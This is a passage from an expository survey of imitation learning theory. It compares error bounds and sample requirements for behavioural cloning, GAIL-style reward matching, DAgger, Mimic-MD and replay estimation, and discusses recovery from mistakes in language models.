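The quantity ρ is no use for a stochastic expert, because even a perfect copy that makes its own random choices will often disagree with it. Foster and colleagues therefore work with D² directly and measure how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward:

σ² = Σₕ E[ (V*ₕ(sₕ) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ))² ], with sₕ, aₕ drawn by running π*

They prove that the gap is at most of order

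√(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·log(n)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

The second term is the deterministic bound with an extra log(n). The first term shrinks more slowly as n grows, but it vanishes when σ = 0, which happens when the expert is deterministic or chooses at random only between equally good actions. Every optimal expert meets this condition, because it never takes an action that is worse than another.

The proof adds up V*ₕ(sₕ) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) along a trajectory. The average of this sum is zero when the expert acts and, by the performance difference lemma, equals the gap in expected return between expert and clone when the clone acts. A small Hellinger distance limits how much the two averages can differ, provided the sum has small variance under both policies. Under the expert, the variance is σ². Under the clone, the sum might grow to order H even when R is small. To prevent this, the proof stops adding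 terms once the sum passes a threshold slightly above R, which it rarely does when the expert acts.

The number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H². Suppose a 100-step task begins with a fork. One branch earns 1 point per step and the other earns nothing, and the demonstrations don't reveal which is which. The expert goes left about half the time. The learner can't safely commit to one branch, which might lose 50 points relative to the expert, so it has to match the expert's frequency. An estimate from n demonstrations is typically off by 0.5/√n, which changes the expected reward by 50/√n. Reducing this difference to 1 point takes 2,500 demonstrations, or 10,000 if the task has 200 steps. Querying the expert during practice doesn't help, because each episode still shows only one choice at the fork.

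Foster and colleagues use such a construction to prove that every algorithm, interactive or not, has a gap of order √(σ²/n) or more with probability at least 1/8 on some problem. This result concerns unlucky samples and does not imply that the average gap is that large. A frequency estimate is as likely to err in the learner's favour as against it, so the errors can cancel in the average. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the average gap can still fall as 1/n in problems with few states and actions.

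If the same task has a fork at every step, each worth 1 point, σ falls from 50 to 5 because the effects of many small choices largely cancel out, and 25 demonstrations are enough. In general, σ² is at most H times the square of the largest change any single action can make to the expected reward. If that largest change doesn't grow with H, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap is again linear in H. This condition is stricter than requiring a small μ because it also limits how much an action can improve on the expert's usual choice.

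For language models, demonstrations are often text sampled from a stronger model, so the expert is stochastic. If a grader gives each answer 0 or 1, σ² is at most the variance of the score. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that variance is 0.09, whatever the length of its answers. Foster and colleagues conclude that errors build up over long texts probably because something such as the architecture, the data or the optimisation makes it hard to get D² small. They doubt the speculation by Yann LeCun and others that next-token prediction is fundamentally flawed.

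This reading is reasonable, but D² can still grow with sequence length. If two models' next-token distributions differ by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 at every position, then D² over 1,200 tokens is about 1.4, and the bound is too loose to constrain a score between 0 and 1.

### When querying the expert cannot help

With shared parameters and dense reward, the deterministic bound is of order H·log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on this in general, using an example with only two states and two candidate experts. In driving terms, each episode is foggy with probability around 1/n, and the weather stays the same for all H steps whatever the car does. The two candidates steer identically in clear weather and differently in fog. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each foggy step on which it matches the true expert.

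If fog has probability exactly 1/n, there is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations is foggy. The learner then has to guess in fog, and on average it gets half of the foggy steps wrong. Its expected gap is therefore at least 0.37 × ½ × H/n, or about 0.18H/n. This gap is linear in H, but no error compounds, because the mistakes come from one situation that is missing from the demonstrations and lasts for the whole episode.

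Querying the expert doesn't help the learner, because its practice drives are foggy just as rarely. Recoverability doesn't help either, since μ is already 1. Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same limit even when the transitions are known, because a reward fitted to clear-weather drives can't show how the expert steers in fog.

An interactive learner could practise until it meets fog and query the expert only then, which would take a single labelled episode. Foster and colleagues therefore give a second example, in which they count only the episodes where the learner asks for a label. This example has m start states, and the expert may have an unusual habit in one of them. The learner has to ask about a constant fraction of the m states to find the habit, so interaction can reduce the number of labelled episodes by at most a logarithmic factor.

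These results show that no interactive method improves on cloning for every policy class, but interaction can still help on particular problems, such as the fog example with one more state added. Suppose a side road that neither candidate expert ever takes leads to a place where the two would also steer differently. A learner that deliberately takes the side road and asks the expert what it would do there can identify the expert with 99% confidence in about five episodes. Cloning still has a gap of order H/n because the demonstrations never show the side road. DAgger has the same gap because it practises with mixtures of the candidate policies, which never take the side road either. Interaction helps here only if the learner explores deliberately. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived.

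In another example from Foster and colleagues, correcting a mistake is easier than avoiding it. The expert starts by choosing at random from a secret half of N actions. Any action outside this half leads to a state where one particular response restores the full reward. An interactive learner can choose its first action blindly, reach that state within a few episodes and ask the expert for the response. Foster and colleagues prove that a cloner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to N, even though H = 2.

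The proof by Foster and colleagues covers only learners that must return one of the candidate policies, each of which chooses uniformly at random from half of the actions. A learner free to return any policy could earn the full reward by always repeating the first action of a single demonstration. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated example would cover such learners too. They prove a similar result for experts who also report the value of each action.

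All the comparisons in this section assume that Π contains the expert's policy and that the demonstrations are clean samples of the expert's behaviour. If either assumption fails, the case for cloning is weaker.

### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the task's horizon H while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. The experts were neural networks. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly, but it started from new random weights. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at every horizon. The measured gap is therefore the fraction of the expert's reward that the clone loses, which should stay constant as H grows if the gap in the original reward is linear in H.

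In Walker2d, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator earns reward for moving to the right. The fraction of reward the clone lost did not clearly grow as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, where the clone sees only the screen image, the fraction fell slightly between 50 and 300 steps. Foster and colleagues suggest it fell because longer demonstrations contain more examples. The same effect probably helped in Walker2d, since a 500-step demonstration has ten times as many recorded actions as a 50-step one. These results agree with the theory, in which the per-step error has to fall as the task gets longer, but they don't show that a clone with a fixed per-step error would avoid compounding errors.

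The experiments provide little evidence that the log loss is responsible. Training with the squared error gave similar results in Walker2d. In BeamRider, the clone trained with the squared error didn't learn at all from 500 demonstrations, but Foster and colleagues suspect numerical problems or poor settings. They also note that earlier experiments in which DAgger beat cloning used other losses and didn't test how much of the difference came from the loss.

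In one Walker2d training run with the squared error, some versions of the clone had almost the same validation loss but earned very different rewards. An estimate of the Hellinger distance still separated the versions that earned high rewards from those that earned low ones. With the log loss, both the validation loss and the Hellinger estimate tracked the reward well.

Two other tasks gave less favourable results. In a simple driving game, a car had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal after H steps, and the gap grew slightly with H. In the Dyck task, a small transformer received the start of a sequence of round, square and curly brackets and had to close them all in the right order with exactly H more symbols. The gap grew with H here too, even though the transformer shared its weights across positions and R didn't change, since a valid sequence scored 1 and any other scored 0.

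Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert having to solve a harder problem when the sequence is longer. They trained a new expert for each length and measured its complexity as the product of the norms of its weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew markedly with H in the Dyck task and much less in the driving game, matching the pattern in the gaps. The explanation fits the theory, because a more complex expert requires a larger log|Π|. But it rests on a rough measure of complexity and only two tasks, and no experiment lengthened the bracket sequences while holding the expert's complexity fixed.

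## How a learned reward and practice runs give a linear bound

Behavioural cloning measures its error on the expert's states, so a proof of its performance must include a bound on how much reward that error loses once the clone is in control. A learner that can practise in the environment can run its own policy and compare the results with the demonstrations. It doesn't know the true reward, so it makes the comparison under every reward in a large class of candidates. If the expert doesn't score much higher than the learner under any of them, the same holds under the true reward, as long as the true reward is in the class.

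### Imitation as a game

Let F be the class of candidate rewards. Each candidate f gives a number between 0 and 1 to every state and action, and J_f(π) is the expected total of f over an episode when π acts. The learner looks for the policy that solves

min over π ∈ Π of max over f ∈ F of [ J_f(π*) − J_f(π) ]

This is a game between two players. The reward player picks the f that gives the expert the largest lead over π, and the policy player changes π to reduce that lead. If Π contains the expert's policy, copying it brings the lead to zero. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also assume that F contains the negative of every reward in it. A policy that beats the expert under f then falls behind under −f, so the learner gains nothing by outdoing the expert.

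The simplest reward classes are weighted sums of a few features, such as whether the car is in its lane and how fast it is going. The expected total reward then depends only on the average of each feature, so the learner matches the expert once their averages agree. Statisticians call such averages moments, and Swamy and colleagues call the whole family of methods moment matching.

Training alternates between the players:

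1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Change f so that the expert's trajectories score higher and the learner's score lower.
3. Treat f as the reward and improve the policy with reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat until no f in the class gives the expert a worthwhile lead.

The third step takes the most computation. Many older methods solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for every new f. The players can also keep changing without settling, because the best policy for one reward may be a poor one for the next. The usual remedy is to change one player only gradually, as in DAgger, and keep some randomness in the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows only polynomially with H and with the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. But a single round may still require a hard search for a good policy.

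### GAIL

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version of the game, GAIL, by adapting a method for generating images. Its reward player is a classifier D, a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner rather than the expert. The policy receives a reward of −log D at each step, so its reward is higher for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert. In each round, the classifier takes one training step on fresh data, and then the policy takes one reinforcement learning step, which is limited in how much it can change the policy.

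In the 100-step drive from the earlier sections, the expert is always in its lane and steering correctly, and the clone does the same on 95.1% of steps. For this state and action, the best possible classifier gives a probability of 0.951/(0.951 + 1) ≈ 0.49 that the pair came from the clone, which earns a reward of 0.72. For anything on the verge, it gives a probability of 1, which earns nothing. The verge scores badly only because the clone goes there and the expert doesn't, not because anyone labelled it as bad, and cloning has no way to detect that difference.

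When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 0.5 at every step they take, so each step earns the same reward of 0.69. The final reward is therefore useless for training another policy. Ho and Ermon accept this because they aim to learn a policy directly and use the reward only to train it.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the game ends with a policy π̂, and let ε_r be the largest lead per step that any reward in F still gives the expert. For every f in F,

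J_f(π*) − J_f(π̂) ≤ ε_r·H

If the true reward is in F, the inequality holds for it too, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_r·H

This is the whole proof. Swamy and colleagues have an extra factor of 2, which comes only from the way they scale the rewards.

If the learner drifts onto the verge at step 10 and stays there for the other 90 steps, J_f(π̂) already includes all the lost reward, and therefore so does ε_r. The derivation for cloning multiplies the number of chances to make a mistake by the reward at stake afterwards, but this proof doesn't need to. The factor H only turns an average per step back into a total. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, the expert's lead under that reward is at most 1/H per step, and H cancels.

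No smaller bound can hold in general. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a learner that falls off a cliff at the first step with probability ε and can never climb back. It loses about ε per step on average, or εH over H steps.

Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted tasks. GAIL with an ideal classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the states and actions the learner visits and those the expert visits. If this divergence is at most ε, the gap is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ), which is linear in the effective horizon. The square root makes the bound loose when ε is small. For example, in the 100-step drive the divergence is about 0.017 and its square root is 0.13, but the clone loses only 0.049 per step.

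### Choosing the class of rewards

The derivation fails if F does not contain the true reward. Xu and colleagues give an extreme case in which F contains only constant functions, so every policy scores the same as the expert, even one that drives badly. If some f in F is always within α of the true reward, a weaker bound of (ε_r + 2α)H still holds.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two older methods that use weighted sums of features. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both older methods produced policies that did worse than random actions. They had as much practice as GAIL, so they probably failed because no weighted sum of those features described the expert's behaviour.

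A very large class has a different problem: it penalises harmless differences from the expert. In the three-row task described earlier, the safest choice is to move up a row at the start. If F contains only the true reward, which is given for staying in the top two rows, the learner can move up without losing any reward. But if F also contains a reward for staying in the middle row, where the expert always is, a learner that moves up scores far below the expert under that reward. The game then favours staying in the middle row, as cloning does. A larger class also makes it harder to estimate the expert's lead from a limited number of demonstrations.

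When the learner is a language model, the reward player can find many differences that have little to do with quality. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, learned rewards from demonstrations written by GPT-4, with much smaller models as learners. They argue that a classifier trained to tell GPT-4's answers from the learner's can succeed by using verb choice or formatting, which makes it a poor guide to quality. They instead fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations and trained the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because these two models are closely related, their answers differ mostly in what fine-tuning changed.

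This reward worked best of those they learned from demonstrations. They used it to pick the best of many sampled answers, without further training. GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer in 93% of comparisons on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. These figures probably overstate the method's advantage, because GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations and the ordinary answer was a single sample rather than the best of many.

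### Three kinds of matching

Swamy and colleagues show that the practice runs matter more to the linear bound than the learned reward does. They describe most imitation methods as versions of the same game that differ in what f represents and in whose states the players use.

In reward matching, f is a reward, and the players compare its total on the learner's trajectories with its total on the expert's. In off-policy value matching, they use only the expert's states, comparing the expert's action with the one the learner would choose, and f represents the total reward from that point on if the learner acts. In on-policy value matching, they make the same comparison on the learner's states, and f represents the total reward from that point on if the expert takes over. The two kinds of value matching correspond to the two directions of the performance difference lemma.

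Let ε be the difference per step that remains after training, divided by the maximum difference in f between two actions. The bound is ε times that maximum times H.

| What the players match | States used | Most that f can differ | Bound on the gap | Access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Expert's and learner's | 1 | εH | Environment | GAIL |
| Off-policy value | Expert's | H | εH² | Demonstrations only | Behavioural cloning |
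| On-policy value | Learner's | μ | εμH | Environment and expert | DAgger |

The table leaves out constants. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the rates for reward matching and off-policy value matching are the best possible in ε and H. For on-policy value matching, their lower bound is only of order εH, which matches the upper bound when μ is small.

A method can be adversarial and still have a quadratic bound. Swamy and colleagues propose AdVIL, in which an adversary searches for value functions that separate the learner from the expert, using only recorded demonstrations. Its bound is of order εH², the same as cloning's, and in their tests on simulated robots it did about as well as cloning on most tasks. AdRIL, a reward-matching algorithm from the same paper, does practise in the environment, and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it learned a strong policy from far fewer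 demonstrations than cloning needed. But with enough demonstrations, cloning also reached the expert's level on the tasks where they compared the two, so compounding errors can't have been a serious obstacle there.

Reward matching never needs to query the expert, and its bound has no μ, but the strength of this advantage depends on the definition of ε.

### The same clone has two different errors

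The clone in the 100-step drive has an error of ε = 0.001 on the expert's states and loses 4.9 points, so ε_r is at least 4.9/100 = 0.049. At that value, the reward bound ε_r·H is 4.9, almost the same as the cloning bound of 5, because the second factor of H is now inside ε_r.

In the table below, the clone keeps the same action error while the task gets longer.

| H | Action error ε | Reward difference per step ε_r | Gap ε_r·H |
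|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 502 |

The bound ε_r·H holds exactly in every row, yet the gap grows faster than linearly in H. So a bound that is linear in H guarantees linear growth in the gap only if the learner can keep ε_r constant as the task gets longer.

Liu and colleagues list the bounds for cloning and adversarial methods side by side, with a separate symbol for each method's error. Xu and colleagues state explicitly that their linear result doesn't make GAIL better than cloning overall. Comparing εH² with εH by setting both errors to the same number assumes what the comparison is supposed to prove, that the learned-reward method can make its error as small as cloning's.

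Whether it can depends on the task. Suppose first that the car can steer back from the verge. The learner reaches the verge on about one practice drive in ten, tries different actions there, and receives a reward from f for getting back into the lane. Once it does this as reliably as it steers in the lane, ε_r falls from 0.049 to 0.001 and the gap falls to 0.1.

Now suppose a cliff replaces the verge. Practice can't teach the learner to climb back, so the learner has to avoid falling. To reach ε_r = 0.001, it must reduce its action error to about 0.00002, or one mistake in 50,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some tasks of this kind a fixed rate of wrong actions causes a gap of order H², even if the learner practises or can query the expert. Practice may still help, because the learner can use f to identify which mistakes are serious, but the linear bound doesn't remove the difficulty.

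Finding a good policy can also be much harder with a learned reward than with cloning. Swamy and colleagues describe a task in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state and the expert always takes the last action on the list. With three actions and 100 steps, a reward-matching learner may have to search among 3¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Cloning involves only 100 separate three-way choices, because the demonstrations supply the right state at each step. Starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations can spare the reward-matching learner much of its search. Liu and colleagues warn that even in ordinary tasks, adversarial methods are sensitive to their settings and often fail to converge.

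### GAIL and cloning in experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained on the true reward. On the humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did very well and needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

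GAIL needed a lot of practice to get its good results, about as many steps in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce this number. Their results show that practice can make up for a shortage of demonstrations, which is useful if simulator runs are easier to get than an expert's time.

These tests didn't vary the horizon, but Xu and colleagues did, by changing the discount factor on three simulated robots, with only three expert trajectories for each task. As the effective horizon grew, cloning's performance relative to the expert fell behind GAIL's, as the theory predicts. But with many demonstrations, cloning was competitive, because its error was so small that the extra factor of the horizon hardly mattered. This may help explain why Foster and colleagues saw no clear growth in the relative gap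 when they lengthened the Walker2d task. Xu and colleagues' results rest on only three training runs per method.

### Recovering from mistakes in text

The best argument for practice is that the learner can recover from a mistake. A car can return to the middle of its lane, but a standard language model can only add tokens, so a wrong token stays in every later state. If no demonstration begins with the same words, the model can't return to any state that the expert visited. Swamy and colleagues conclude in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the usual argument for interaction doesn't apply to language models unless they can backtrack.

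In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave a language model a backspace action that deletes the last token. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on a version of the imitation game. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens also determine the reward, so the method needs no separate reward network. To show the model what backspace is for, they occasionally inserted a wrong token followed by a backspace into the training text.

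On arithmetic problems in unusual number bases, the resulting model was more accurate than models trained by cloning. When the researchers started its answer with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four printed examples, though it didn't always reach the right answer afterwards. The advantage over cloning was small when the training data contained no inserted mistakes, because the model had then never seen backtracking used.

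On ordinary web text, the new method scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a model's samples resemble human writing and has a maximum of 1. Ordinary likelihood training scored 0.85, and 0.84 with backspace added, so the extra action didn't improve the score by itself. The new model was slightly worse at predicting the next token of human text, so it had a larger error on the expert's states, but it produced more human-like text when it wrote by itself. This illustrates the distinction between ε and ε_r in a real model. However, the differences are modest, and these scores don't show how well the new objective would work without backspace.

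Some language models can already revise what they have written. Diffusion language models fill in a block of text over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. *TIPS* (2026) tests such a model by replacing up to eight visible tokens with random ones. With eight replacements in the first block, 5,830 of the original tokens were restored by the end, 5,011 of them by the model's learned policy and the rest by a fixed final step. Restoring the exact token isn't always necessary, since a different one can also lead to a correct answer.

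For the same reason, a model that can only append can still recover from a mistake. Suppose it writes a wrong sign at token 300 of a 1,200-token solution, then redoes the calculation correctly from token 500. The wrong sign is still there, but a grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks. For this grader, μ can be close to zero, as long as the model has enough tokens left to make the correction. In the bracket task of the previous section, a single wrong bracket makes the whole sequence invalid, so μ is as large as the reward. Whether a text is recoverable therefore depends on the grader as well as on the rule that tokens stay in place.

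Corrections are easier to analyse if each reasoning step counts as one action. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) defines a decision process that works this way, in which the model marks the end of each step. The model still cannot delete earlier text, but it can add a correction as a single action.

Polished solutions rarely contain corrections, so a clone trained on them has little chance to learn to make them. A reward for the final answer can reinforce corrections that the model happens to make during practice runs. But cloning can also teach corrections if the data include them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model on partial solutions that contain an error, each followed by a correct continuation. The loss covers only the continuation, so the model doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. *PALADIN* (2025) does something similar for models that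 use software tools, giving extra weight in the loss to the steps that recover from a tool failure. Both are closer to DAgger than to GAIL, because the model learns the right response to a bad state from an example.

Practice with a reward can also fail to teach recovery, because the model has to try the right action by chance before the reward can reinforce it. *PivotOPD* (2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a model carries out through text commands. After a serious mistake, the model rarely tries the action that would correct it, so ordinary on-policy updates provide almost no signal for learning to recover. In PivotOPD, a teacher with extra information supplies the recovery actions during training. On 72 recorded mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often as the original model, without help from the teacher.

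## How many demonstrations each method needs

Cloning's bound of εH² and the reward methods' bound of ε_r·H depend on different errors, so comparing the methods requires knowing how small each error gets with n demonstrations. The most precise results are for problems with few states, where a policy is a table and theorists can count the entries that the demonstrations fill in.

Let S be the number of states. The results below assume a separate policy table for each step, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a deterministic expert, except for the results on stochastic experts at the end. The gap is an average over the random draw of the demonstrations, except in results about unlucky samples.

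### Cloning and the states it never saw

A clone in this setting copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover and guesses in all others. If the expert is in a given state at step t with probability p, all n demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the clone's average error rate. This product is small for common states, because the demonstrations almost always include them, and for very rare states, because the expert seldom visits them. It is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is still below 0.37/n. Summing over all S states gives an average error rate of at most 0.37·S/n at each step, and Ross and Bagnell's argument then gives a gap of order S·H²/n.

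Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved this bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because one visit to a state reveals the expert's choice there.

They also proved that no algorithm can improve on S·H²/n in general. Their example consists mostly of states with p = 1/(n + 1), the worst value in the calculation above. With n = 999 and S = 12, one state is a dead end that never earns anything, ten rare states each come up with probability 1/1,000, and a common state comes up the rest of the time. Outside the dead end, the expert's action earns 1 and the next state is again drawn at random. The other action leads to the dead end for good. The expert's action varies randomly across states and steps.

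At any given step, each rare state has a 37% chance of being absent from the demonstrations. The clone therefore reaches an unfamiliar state with probability 0.0037 per step. The demonstrations contain no information about the right action there, so it picks the wrong one half the time. It loses 8.8 points on average over 100 steps and 33 over 200.

Querying the expert during practice doesn't help either. If the learner takes any action other than the expert's, it spends the rest of the episode in the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces one more ordinary demonstration. Since μ is about H here, DAgger's guarantee is quadratic too.

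This is consistent with the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues because each step here has its own table. If the learner knew that the expert used the same table at every step, the 999 demonstrations would provide 99,900 draws of the state. The chance of missing a given rare state would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the gap would nearly disappear.

### Matching how often the expert visits each state

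The dead-end problem would also be easy if the learner knew the transitions. In an unfamiliar state, it could work out which action leads to the dead end, find that no demonstration goes there, and choose the other action.

Reward methods such as GAIL can use this kind of information. Their simplest version for small state spaces measures how often each state-action pair appears at each step of the demonstrations, then searches for the policy whose frequencies are closest to these in total variation. This is the imitation game from the previous section with every reward between 0 and 1 allowed.

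Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, analysed this method on tasks where a wrong action leads to a dead end. With known transitions, it loses at most 1 point however long the task is, even with very few demonstrations. A wrong action in an unfamiliar state would spoil the match with the expert at every later step, so the method avoids such actions except at the last step, which has no later steps to guide it. This may help explain why GAIL and similar methods can nearly match an expert on simulated walking tasks of 1,000 steps after a single demonstration, since a robot that falls over usually earns nothing more.

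On other tasks, matching does worse. The expert is one of the candidate policies, so the best match is at least as close to the data as the expert is, and therefore at most twice as far from the expert as the data is. With S states and n demonstrations, the observed frequencies at each step are typically off by about √(S/n), and this error can lower the reward at every step. The gap is therefore of order H·√(S/n). This is linear in H, but halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations, while cloning needs only twice as many.

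*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this slower rate can occur, using a problem with two states. Suppose the states are a fast lane and a slow lane, and n = H = 100. The car starts in the slow lane with probability 1/√n, or 10%, and otherwise in the fast lane. On the first move, every action from the fast lane leads to either lane with equal probability. From the slow lane, the expert's action also leads to either lane with equal probability, but a second action keeps the car in the slow lane. After the first move, the car stays in its lane, earning 1 per step in the fast lane and nothing in the slow lane.

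The expert ends up in each lane half the time. Suppose that, by chance, 55 of the 100 demonstrations end up in the slow lane. The learner can reproduce that share exactly by always choosing the second action in the slow lane, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. This makes the match worse at the first step and better at the other 99, but the learner loses about 5 points per episode. A clone would copy the expert's action from the demonstrations that started in the slow lane and lose nothing. The chance of seeing 55 or more slow-lane demonstrations is 18%.

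### When cloning wins and when matching wins

If we drop constants, cloning's bound of S·H²/n is smaller than matching's bound of H·√(S/n) once n exceeds S·H². With S = 10 and n = 4,000, the bounds for a 10-step task are 0.25 for cloning and 0.5 for matching. For a 100-step task they are 25 and 5, and matching keeps the smaller bound until n reaches 100,000. The dropped constants could move this crossover considerably.

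Both rates are tight, but on different problems. The dead-end problem is hard for cloning and easy for matching, and the two-lane problem is the reverse. Training both policies and keeping the better one doesn't guarantee a small gap, because Swamy and colleagues point out that both methods can still have large gaps if a coin toss decides which of the two problems the learner faces.

### Copying where there is data and matching elsewhere

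Cloning ignores the transitions. Matching ignores the fact that the learner already knows what the expert does in familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called Mimic-MD, for learners that know the transitions:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves, and copy the expert in every state and step that the first half covers.
2. In the second half, look only at trajectories that have already reached a state the first half missed, and count the states and actions from that point on.
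3. Choose the remaining actions so that the policy's own frequencies on such trajectories match these counts as closely as possible.

Maximum likelihood can't determine the choice in the third step, because every policy that agrees with the demonstrations fits them equally well, whatever it does in states the demonstrations don't include.

The improvement comes from having less to estimate. By step t, the chance that the expert has reached an uncovered state is at most of order S·t/n. Estimating how a total probability m is spread over S states from n samples gives an error of about √(S·m/n). Substituting m = S·t/n gives an error of S·√t/n at step t, and summing over the H steps gives a gap of order S·H^(3/2)/n. For S = 10, H = 100 and n = 4,000, the gap is 2.5 points, compared with 25 for cloning and 5 for plain matching.

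The table turns these rates into numbers of demonstrations for S = 10 and H = 100, again without constants.

| Method | Needs the transitions | Demonstrations for a gap of 5 | Demonstrations for a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | No | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Plain matching | Yes | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Mimic-MD | Yes | 2,000 | 20,000 |

In their 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues compare these figures with the rate for reinforcement learning with the true reward and no demonstrations, which is of order √(H³SA/n) for n practice episodes and A possible actions. With two actions, a gap of 5 would take 800,000 episodes. The comparison is not exact, because the gap for reinforcement learning is measured from the best possible policy, and the expert may be worse than that. Still, in the worst case, reaching a given gap takes far fewer demonstrations than episodes of trial and error.

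### Whether H^(3/2) is the limit

Even with known transitions, no method can have a gap below order S·H/n in general. A rare starting state that lasts the whole episode, like the fog in the earlier example, is enough to prove this. That left a factor of √H between the lower bound and Mimic-MD's guarantee. The 2021 paper showed that with three or more states, every learner has a gap of order H^(3/2)/n with at least some constant probability on some problem. With only two states, Mimic-MD's gap is almost linear in H. The paper also showed how to compute Mimic-MD's policy in polynomial time, which the original formulation had left in doubt.

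The proof uses a fork in the road that the expert rarely reaches. At each step, a car on the main road has a 1/n chance of reaching the fork. The expert turns left at some steps and right at others, with no pattern. One branch earns 1 at every later step and the other earns nothing, but the learner doesn't know which branch earns the reward. At more than a third of the steps, no demonstration shows which way the expert would turn.

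By step t, the probability that the expert has gone left is roughly a sum of t terms, each equal to 1/n or 0. A fixed fraction of these terms are unknown. Errors in estimating them partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the sum is of order √t/n, and summing this over H steps gives H^(3/2)/n.

An optimal expert would make this problem much easier because it would always take the rewarded branch. One demonstration that reached the fork would then reveal the right turn for every step. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the gap in this example falls to nearly H/n if the expert is optimal. For three-state problems with a reward only at the last step, the gap falls to nearly 1/n and doesn't grow with H. When the transitions are unknown, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case. They left open whether an average gap of order S·H/n is possible in general. Results from 2026 also give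 inverse reinforcement learning a 1/n rate, under assumptions that a later section explains.

### Replay estimation

Mimic-MD needs a list of the states that the demonstrations cover. A robot with continuous joint angles never visits exactly the same state twice, so the list would be useless. Swamy and colleagues extend the idea to such problems with replay estimation.

The learner first trains a clone on half of the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator. It keeps each run up to the first state where the clone can't be trusted, and uses the other half of the demonstrations for everything else. It then matches the combined frequencies in the usual way. In the two-lane problem, 10,000 runs would typically put the slow lane's share within half a percentage point of the true 50%. Matching could then typically lose at most about half a point instead of 5.

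For small state spaces, replay estimation has the same rate as Mimic-MD. Under further conditions, Swamy and colleagues obtain a more general bound, again without constants:

gap of replay estimation ≤ (bound for matching) × √(bound for cloning / H)

In the 100-step example, this is 5 × √(25/100) = 2.5. The better the clone, the more replay estimation improves on matching.

Swamy and colleagues decide where to trust the clone by training several clones from different random starting weights and checking how far their actions differ. This can fail if all the clones make the same mistake, and the disagreement threshold needs tuning. They tested replay estimation on simulated robots, with tasks of about 1,000 steps, at most 20 demonstrations and 100 replays. In one test with 12 demonstrations, it nearly matched the expert while plain matching made little progress. That simulator was almost deterministic,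 so replays had little randomness to average out, though Swamy and colleagues suggest that the random starting positions provided enough. After publication, they fixed bugs and tuned the baseline further, which narrowed replay estimation's advantage on two noisier tasks but didn't remove it.

### Stochastic experts and unknown transitions

Mimic-MD's rate requires a deterministic expert. For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order S·H²·log n/n for a clone that copies the observed action frequencies, and they prove no better bound when the transitions are known. In their proof, they replace the expert with one that draws an action for every state and step in advance and then sticks to it, which gives the same average reward. The clone has the same average reward as a policy that repeats the first recorded action in each state, and that policy differs from the replacement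 expert only in states that no demonstration reached.

The rates for matching and Mimic-MD also assume that the learner knows the transitions exactly, and the main theorem on replay estimation assumes unlimited replays. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts the practice needed to learn the transitions. The learner explores without any reward until its model of the environment is accurate for every policy, then applies a version of Mimic-MD inside the model. It still needs only about S·H^(3/2) demonstrations divided by the target gap, but it also needs about H³S²A practice episodes divided by the square of the gap. In the 100-step example with two actions and a target gap of 5, it needs 2,000 demonstrations and 8 million practice episodes, while cloning needs 20,000 demonstrations and no practice.

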